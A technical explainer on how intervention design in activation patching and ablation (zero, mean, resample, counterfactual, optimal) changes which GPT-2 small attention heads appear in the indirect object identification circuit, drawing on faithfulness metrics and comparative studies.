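# How the design of interventions changes which parts of a neural network look responsible for a behaviour

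## What is a circuit, and how is one tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find a circuit, researchers usually replace the internal signal of one part with another signal while the network runs. If the output changes a good deal, they count that part as responsible.

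Researchers have to decide what counts as "some other signal" and "a good deal", and their choices can affect which parts end up in the circuit. Most of the best-known circuits come from work done between 2022 and 2024 on models that were small even then, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). Each later layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding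 to it.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For a position $i$, a head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over that position and the earlier ones, which sum to one, and then adds to the residual stream the vector

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ (after a rescaling step), the matrix $W_V$ picks out what the head reads there, and $W_O$ fixes how it writes the result. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with "key" vectors at the source positions. A head therefore has three inputs, its queries, keys and values, and an experimenter can tamper with each of them separately.

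MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are small, plain neural networks that work on one position at a time. Only attention heads carry information across positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in all. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

After the last layer, the model converts the final residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. Researchers therefore often measure how firmly a model prefers the right answer by using the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus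 the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution with something else, and later layers will respond to the altered sum. The sum also connects distant layers, since a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still defines a circuit in these terms, as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour, but notes that some recent work uses single neurons or learned "features" as the nodes.

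### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a pair of prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The experiment takes three runs of the model:

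1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations (the internal vectors) of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value stored in the first run.

If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the answer. To put a number on the effect, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and compute

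$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the clean behaviour completely. With invented numbers: if the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching some head, that head scores 0.25. Repeating the third run for every head in the model yields a map of which ones matter.

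In an early use of the method on language models, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed the idea from the statistics of drug trials (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, 2020). Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find which heads and neurons contributed to the difference, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a head or neuron to the value it had with "man".

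A patch can only reveal components that process whatever differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that handle the landmark. Patching from the same sentence in Italian reveals those that detect the language, but may not reveal those that recall facts. The Louvre patch will not reveal components that only detect that a place name should come next, however necessary they are, because both prompts call for a place name.

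*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses "localisation" to mean finding which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. A successful patch does not show what those parts compute. To find out what an attention head is doing, researchers need other evidence, such as which tokens it attends to.

### The choices an experimenter makes

Researchers usually look for a circuit by patching one component at a time. They then test the candidate circuit as a whole by intervening on many components at once. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six decisions that go into such a test, plus the choice of metric.

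- How large is a component? It can be a whole layer, a head, one of a head's three inputs, or a single neuron. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers each, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.
- Does the intervention hit a node or an edge? Replacing a node's output changes what every later component reads. Replacing an edge changes it for a single receiver. A path, a whole chain of edges, is more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.
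- What goes in place of the activation? Zeros (zero ablation), an average over a dataset (mean ablation) and the value from another prompt (resample ablation) are the common options, and they remove different things. Some experimenters instead create a corrupted run by adding random noise to the token vectors.
- At which token positions? An experimenter can intervene everywhere, or spare a component at the positions where the circuit is supposed to use it.
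- In which direction? Noising means putting corrupted activations into a clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising means putting clean activations into a corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising is a test of what is necessary and denoising a test of what is sufficient, and that neither result implies the other.
- Which set of components does the intervention cover, the circuit or everything outside it?
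- What does the experimenter read off at the end? Besides the logit difference there is the probability of the right answer, plain accuracy, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's whole output distribution has moved.

The result that supports a circuit depends on whether the experimenter noises or denoises, and on whether they intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Noising the circuit should make performance collapse, while noising everything outside it should leave performance intact. Denoising the circuit should restore the right answer, while denoising everything outside it should leave the model as wrong as before. Researchers have used both noising everything outside the circuit and denoising the circuit to test whether a circuit is faithful, but the two tests are not equivalent. As Miller and colleagues point out, clean activations patched into a corrupted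 run at the circuit's components can travel onwards through connections outside the circuit. Noising every edge outside the circuit prevents this, because those edges then carry only corrupted activations.

Miller and colleagues then reviewed seven well-known studies. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. Meng, Bau and colleagues studied factual recall (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022), and Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the choice between two names (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for circuits (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). The other three studies, all from 2023, covered completing Python documentation (Heimersheim and Janiak), picking a later year in the "greater-than" task (Hanna, Liu and Variengien), and recalling which sport an athlete plays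 (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues).

| Study | Components | Unit | Replacement | Positions | Clean signal | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | heads, neurons | node | other prompt | all | restored | circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | layers | node | other prompt | specific | restored | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | heads | path to find, node to test | mean | specific | removed | outside |
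| Conmy and colleagues | heads, MLPs | edge | other prompt | all | removed | outside |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | heads | node | other prompt | specific to find, all to test | restored | circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | other prompt | all | removed | outside |
| Nanda and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | other prompt | specific | removed | outside |

No two rows describe the same design. Hanna and colleagues' design differs from Nanda and colleagues' only in the token positions, and from Conmy and colleagues' only in using paths instead of edges. The metrics also varied. Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence, while Heimersheim and Janiak used top-k accuracy (whether the right answer is among the model's first few guesses). Each design suited its purpose, but the scores they produce are not on the same scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, still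 found the metrics for circuits "largely not standardized", and built a benchmark with fixed prompts and formulas to help standardize them.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The study by Wang and colleagues has drawn the most follow-up work of the seven. Its task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". IOI remains a standard test. MIB includes it, and Li and Subramani ran it in 2026 on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

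Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object (Mary) a higher probability than the subject (John) 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The task can be done by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues reported that 26 attention heads implement roughly this procedure.

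| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John", with the help of the previous token heads |
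| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly, take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

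They found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a technique they introduced and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised. Each IOI sentence gets a partner with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. To measure the effect of a sender head on a receiver, the experimenter runs both sentences and stores the activations. In a third run, on the original sentence, the experimenter replaces the sender's output with its value from the partner sentence, keeps all other heads frozen at their original values, and records the receiver's new input. In a fourth run, only the receiver gets this altered input, and everything after it computes as usual. The change in logit difference is the effect of the direct path from sender to receiver, excluding paths through other heads between them.

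Path patching from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and they appear to copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' value and output matrices, the same name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called these heads name movers. They found the four S-inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries, and found 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values. Patching into the keys led them to the rest of the early heads, including 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is more diffuse and which they labelled "fuzzy".

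The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in activations from sentences in which they had scrambled or swapped one or both. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

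Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly. They knocked out all three name movers to check that they had missed nothing, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then reran path patching on the model without them and kept the eight strongest new heads as backups, using a 2% threshold that they called arbitrary.

### Faithfulness

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it and checked whether the model could still do the task. They used mean ablation, averaging over the three-name sentences separately for each template. The circuit includes each of its heads only at certain token positions, so they also ablated those heads at all other positions. This left 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position intact.

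Faithfulness is the extent to which a circuit left on its own in this way reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit with everything else ablated. Wang and colleagues measured

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues write the score directly as a percentage, $100 \times F(C)/F(M)$. Mueller and colleagues use a version that subtracts a baseline from both:

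$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F(\varnothing)$ is the score of a model with all components ablated. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same formula to compare entries in a community competition. The baseline matters whenever the fully ablated model still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. If the ablated model kept a logit difference of 1.0, a circuit with a difference of 3.10 would score 82% against a full model with 3.56.

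The 87% also depends on leaving the MLP layers intact. Wang and colleagues left them out of the circuit but did not ablate them when testing it. In a separate experiment, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together drove the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads are an account of how information moves between positions while the MLP layers run as usual.

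A circuit can also score well while leaving out heads that contribute to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup name movers, the negative name movers or the three fuzzy heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. The negative heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out can offset the loss from leaving out heads that raise it. Removing both negative heads from the larger circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's. For similar reasons, Mueller and colleagues have since split faithfulness into two scores, one that rewards performance and one that penalises any departure from the full model, in either direction.

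Wang and colleagues added two criteria of their own. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least after some other heads are removed. All 26 heads passed, though a few accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness, which is harder to meet, requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a single class. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

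## What does each kind of ablation remove?

Ideally, an ablation would remove the information that a component supplies and change nothing else. None of the usual replacement values does exactly that, because some leave part of the information in place and all can pass false information to later layers.

Write $c(x)$ for a component's activation on a prompt $x$, and $M(x, a)$ for the model's output on $x$ when an experimenter overwrites that activation with $a$. The normal output is then $M(x) = M(x, c(x))$. Let $D$ be the collection of prompts under study, such as the IOI sentences. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main options as follows:

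| Ablation | What replaces $c(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[c(X')]$, the average over prompts $X'$ from $D$ |
| Resample | $c(X')$ for a single random prompt $X'$ from $D$ |
| Counterfactual | $c(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ rewrites $x$ to drop the information the task needs |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[c(\pi(X'))]$, the average over rewritten prompts |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage across $D$ |

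For IOI, $\pi(x)$ is the same kind of three-name partner sentence that path patching uses. Many papers use "resample ablation" for the counterfactual kind as well. Gaussian noise, which distorts an activation without fully replacing it, matters mainly in work on factual recall.

### What stays and what goes

Any activation can be written as $c(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over $D$ and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain how zero and mean ablation differ. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

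Suppose a head always signals that the next word should be a name. The correct next word in every IOI sentence is a name, so the mean activation $\mu$ contains this signal. Zero ablation removes the signal. Mean ablation preserves it, and so does resample ablation, because the other prompt's activation contains the same signal.

What counts as constant depends on $D$. An average over IOI sentences retains the information that a name comes next, while an average over ordinary web text would mostly lose it and would behave much more like zero ablation. A reader made this point in a comment on a forum post by Miller and colleagues, who agreed that "mean ablation" means little until one names the dataset. Averages can also leak information about individual prompts. IOI sentences differ in length, and at the last position of the longest one, the "average" is just that sentence's own activation.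 Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Counterfactual ablation removes the least information. When only the names in the prompt are changed, the replacement value still reflects the sentence template and the position of every word. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement depends on the prompt $x$. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total ablations because their replacement values are independent of the prompt.

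### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can worsen the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing introduces false information, which may lead the model to process $x$ as if it were some other prompt, or may conflict with what the intact components supply, producing a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

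They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Intact, it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappeared, a reasonable model would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss (measured as KL divergence) of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Patching in the activation from the other input removes the same information, but the classifier then gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

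A real model behaves similarly when recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues report that mean ablation leaves accuracy at 33%, the rate of random guessing, while resample ablation takes it to 0%. The resampled activations push the model towards a specific wrong sport.

Setting a head's output to zero is no more neutral. In most models, heads never output exactly zero during training, so later layers may react in arbitrary ways. Models trained with dropout are an exception, because dropout zeroes random parts of the network during training and the rest learns to work without them. But dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes circuits harder to find. When Li and Janson zero a head, they leave its output unchanged at the first token position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. Heads may attend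 to that token when nothing else in the text stands out.

The mean has a similar weakness, since an average of real activations need not resemble any of them. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts numbers and has a module that is irrelevant on the data being studied. By accident, the model outputs larger numbers when the module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will therefore make the module look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

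### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with a question: how well could the model have done on $D$ without this component? They measure the damage with the ablation loss gap,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, A),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $A$ is the replacement value and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between the ablated and the normal output. If two methods both remove everything the component says about the prompt, and one does more damage, the loss of information cannot explain the extra damage. So they look for the replacement with the smallest gap:

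$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The proof that no total ablation can beat $a^*$ is short. Let $g(a)$ be the gap for a fixed constant $a$. Take any method whose replacement $A$ is independent of the prompt. Knowing the value of $A$ then tells us nothing about which prompt it met, so the method's gap is the average of $g$ over the values that $A$ can take. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, and therefore

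$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[g(A)] = \Delta$$

$A$ is a single constant in zero and mean ablation, and random in resample ablation. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its $A$ depends on the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any increase in loss beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ under a total ablation is due to spoofing. $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ may itself include some spoofing, because there may be no value that later layers treat as "no information".

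There is no exact formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each token position. If everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, the mean would already be optimal. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which deals with pruning networks, derives an approximation for each coordinate of a head's output:

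$$a^* \approx \frac{\sum_s \eta_s h_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s \eta_s}$$

Here $h_s$ is the head's output on sample $s$, $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and $\eta_s$ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the output changes. Samples with higher curvature get more weight. If the curvature is the same for every sample and the gradients sum to zero, the formula reduces to the plain mean.

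### How much the choice matters for single components

To see how much the six methods differ in practice, Li and Janson used each one to ablate GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP layers, one at a time, on the IOI task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
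| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |

On this interpretation, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the zero-ablation gap for the median component, 67% of the mean-ablation gap and 82% of the resample-ablation gap. The counterfactual-ablation gap is close to the optimal-ablation gap for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so the two must differ greatly for a minority of components.

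The rank correlations show that spoofing does not inflate every gap by the same factor, which would have left the ranking unchanged. Ranking the components by zero ablation gives a substantially different order from ranking them by counterfactual ablation, so a circuit made of the top components may differ too. It is harder to say by how much, because the correlation covers all 156 components, and reshuffling those that hardly matter would lower it without changing the top of the list. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as a benchmark because they consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, but it is not ground truth.

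*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a more direct check by measuring how well a ranking picks out the backup heads of the IOI circuit. The score (AUC) is the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random head of another kind, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. The choice of replacement made little difference to the paper's own method, which ablates heads jointly and scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

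The choice also matters less for larger interventions. When Li and Subramani removed whole circuits from models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.98 for circuits of neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a difference within the spread between runs. Both studies chose their components before comparing replacements, so they show that the damage is similar, but not whether each replacement would have picked out the same components.

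The 2026 forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* gives a counterexample, from a search for the head behind a learned feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated phrases. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head increased it by 7%. The result covers one feature in one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact numbers.

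### A model whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which ablation identifies it correctly. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are the letter x. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program needs only the first MLP layer, which marks the x's, and the second head, which averages the marks.

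The head also has a direct edge from the input. This edge carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, to tell which characters came earlier. Whether the edge counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation. Zero ablation includes it, because removing the positions makes the model fail. Resample ablation excludes it, because each position has the same code in every input, so swapping in another input's activation changes nothing the head uses. Mean ablation also excludes it if the mean is taken separately at each position, because averaging identical codes gives the same code.

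Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion and a second compiled model, Reverse, to test three ways of finding circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose ablation makes little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can ablate together while keeping the output close to the original. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component. All three methods used resample ablation, but the reference circuits consisted of the edges needed under zero ablation. A search that correctly dropped the position edge was therefore penalised for missing it, and none of the three methods recovered the full reference circuit.

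Miller and colleagues redefined the reference as the edges needed under resample ablation, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly. They had also switched subnetwork probing and head importance scoring from ablating nodes to ablating edges, so the new reference accounts for only part of the improvement in those two methods. ACDC already ablated edges, and changing the reference was enough to make its score perfect.

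### Is there a correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a circuit, because the ablation is also part of the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name, given that a name is due. Li and Janson hold that the ablation with the smallest gap is the single canonical choice for measuring a component's importance.

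The two views differ on X-Proportion. A constant for each token position can reproduce the position codes exactly, so optimal ablation of the disputed edge does not increase the loss. A single constant for all positions would erase the codes and bring the edge back into the circuit. By Li and Janson's accounting, all the damage from zeroing the edge is spoofing. Miller and colleagues would say that zeroing it sets a different task, which needs a bigger circuit that also supplies the positions. The proof does not settle this, because it starts from a fixed $D$ and a fixed loss. Optimal ablation is canonical once someone has specified the task, but Miller and colleagues are worried about how the task is specified.

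Li and Janson raise several objections to their own method. "Importance" has no exact definition, and there may be no rigorous way to show that one summary of a component's effects is the right one. A component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value. A well-chosen constant might also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in the IOI circuit give some reason to doubt that.

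Chan and colleagues prefer resampling partly because other ablations can hide a module's contribution. In another of their toy examples, a model trained with dropout relies on modules 1 and 2, and falls back on module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation (or mean ablation, if the mean is zero) triggers the fallback, so module 2 appears to do nothing. Resampling sends a wrong signal through module 2, and performance drops. Chan and colleagues take that drop as evidence that module 2 matters, whereas Li and Janson would attribute much of it to spoofing.

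The same disagreement came up in the comments on the forum post by Miller and colleagues. A commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute, and argued that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for learning how to reproduce the behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues replied that this was what they had meant. They added that resampling takes no more compute than using the mean, and that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The commenter was thinking of a procedure that does take more compute, because it runs the model with many different replacements and averages the outputs. Mean ablation averages the replacements first and runs the model once, which gives the same result only if the later layers are linear. In Li and Janson's two-input classifier,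 the infinite loss comes from scoring each draw separately. Averaging the outputs over both possible activations before scoring gives 50/50 and a loss of $\log 2$, the same as deletion.

Convenience also affects the choice of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have few non-zero weights, uses mean ablation because early results showed that the resampling test was much harder to pass, and accepts some loss of faithfulness in return. A commenter on a later post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, objects that setting many nodes to zero or to their means lets a search pick a set whose errors cancel by chance, so that a very small circuit gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. They suggest ablating stochastically instead. The objection probably applies more strongly to optimal constants, since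 gradient descent tunes them to produce the right output.

Some recent work compares interventions instead of choosing one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, and reports how much the result depends on the replacement.

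## Which heads enter or leave the indirect object identification circuit?

Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of path patching, and some judgement, to identify their 26 heads. Researchers have since searched GPT-2 small for the same circuit with other methods, and their lists of heads differ. Some heads appear in nearly every list, while others appear only when the prompt is corrupted in one particular way.

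### Six versions of one experiment

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the most direct comparison. They took 500 IOI prompts and corrupted only the second "John", the token that indicates which name to avoid. Token replacement swaps in the other name, so the prompt becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to that token's vector, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors.

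They then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, at all token positions, and measured how far the model moved back towards "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. They measured the effect in three ways, which makes six versions of the experiment. The cells show how many heads of each class they detected.

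| Corruption | Metric | Name movers | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1/3 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 1/3 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 1/3 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
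| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0/3 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0/3 | 0/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |

The duplicate token and induction columns have smaller totals than the classes in the published circuit because they leave out the "fuzzy" heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Head 0.10 passed the threshold in two settings, but its effect was in the wrong direction.

These counts include nine different heads. The S-inhibition heads 7.9 and 8.6, the induction head 5.5 and the negative name mover 10.7 appear in all six settings. The other negative name mover, 11.10, appears in five. The S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.9 each appear in four, and the duplicate token heads 3.0 and 0.10 each appear in two.

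All nine heads belong to the published circuit of 26. If nine of the model's 144 heads were drawn at random, the chance that all of them would be in the circuit is about one in 18 million. The agreement is not fully independent, because Zhang and Nanda used the same prompts and code as Wang and colleagues. The settings differ from the published list only in the heads they miss. No setting detected more than eight heads, and 17 of the 26 were not detected in any setting. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit took both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

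Part of this comes from the threshold, which is relative to the spread of effects across heads. A few heads with very large effects widen that spread and raise the threshold, so heads with moderate effects fall below it. A head missing from the table may therefore still have an effect.

### Which token the experimenter corrupts

The oddest omissions are the name mover heads 9.6 and 10.0. None of the six settings detected them, although path patching to the logits had identified them immediately.

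The likely reason is the choice of token. Changing the second "John" leaves both names available earlier in the sentence, so the two runs differ in the information about which name to avoid. The S-inhibition heads deliver that information to all the name movers. Restoring one S-inhibition head can therefore correct several name movers, whereas restoring one name mover corrects only its own output.

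Zhang and Nanda tested this by corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" instead, either replacing both with random names or adding noise to them, and leaving the second "John" unchanged. All three name movers now appeared in five of the six settings, and only head 9.9 appeared in the sixth (token replacement with probability as the metric). With logit difference as the metric, both negative name movers also appeared. No other heads did, so the S-inhibition heads were no longer detected.

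This makes sense because the corrupted prompt, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring the S-inhibition signal can turn attention away from a name, but only restoring a head whose output carries "Mary" can bring that name back.

The first experiment also could not have found the previous token heads, because it changed the second "John". These heads act at the token after the first "John", and changing a token cannot affect earlier positions. Their clean and corrupted outputs at that token are therefore identical, so patching one over the other has no effect under any metric.

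Something similar may hold for duplicate token heads. After token replacement, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, now "Mary", so a head that mainly signals that a name has occurred before would produce much the same output in both runs. Noise destroys the repetition, which could be why head 3.0 appears only under noise, though Zhang and Nanda did not test this.

Together, the two choices of token bring the number of detected heads to 11 of 26. The 15 undetected heads are 0.1, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 and 7.3, the two previous token heads, and the eight backup name movers.

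### Why head 0.10 looks harmful under noise

Head 0.10, a duplicate token head in the first layer, helps the model answer "Mary" on normal prompts. In the noise experiment, however, restoring its clean output made the model worse at the task. This effect was large enough to count as a detection when measured by probability or KL divergence, and was smaller but still negative when measured by logit difference. Token replacement produced no such effect.

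Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noised vector directly, and they found that its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

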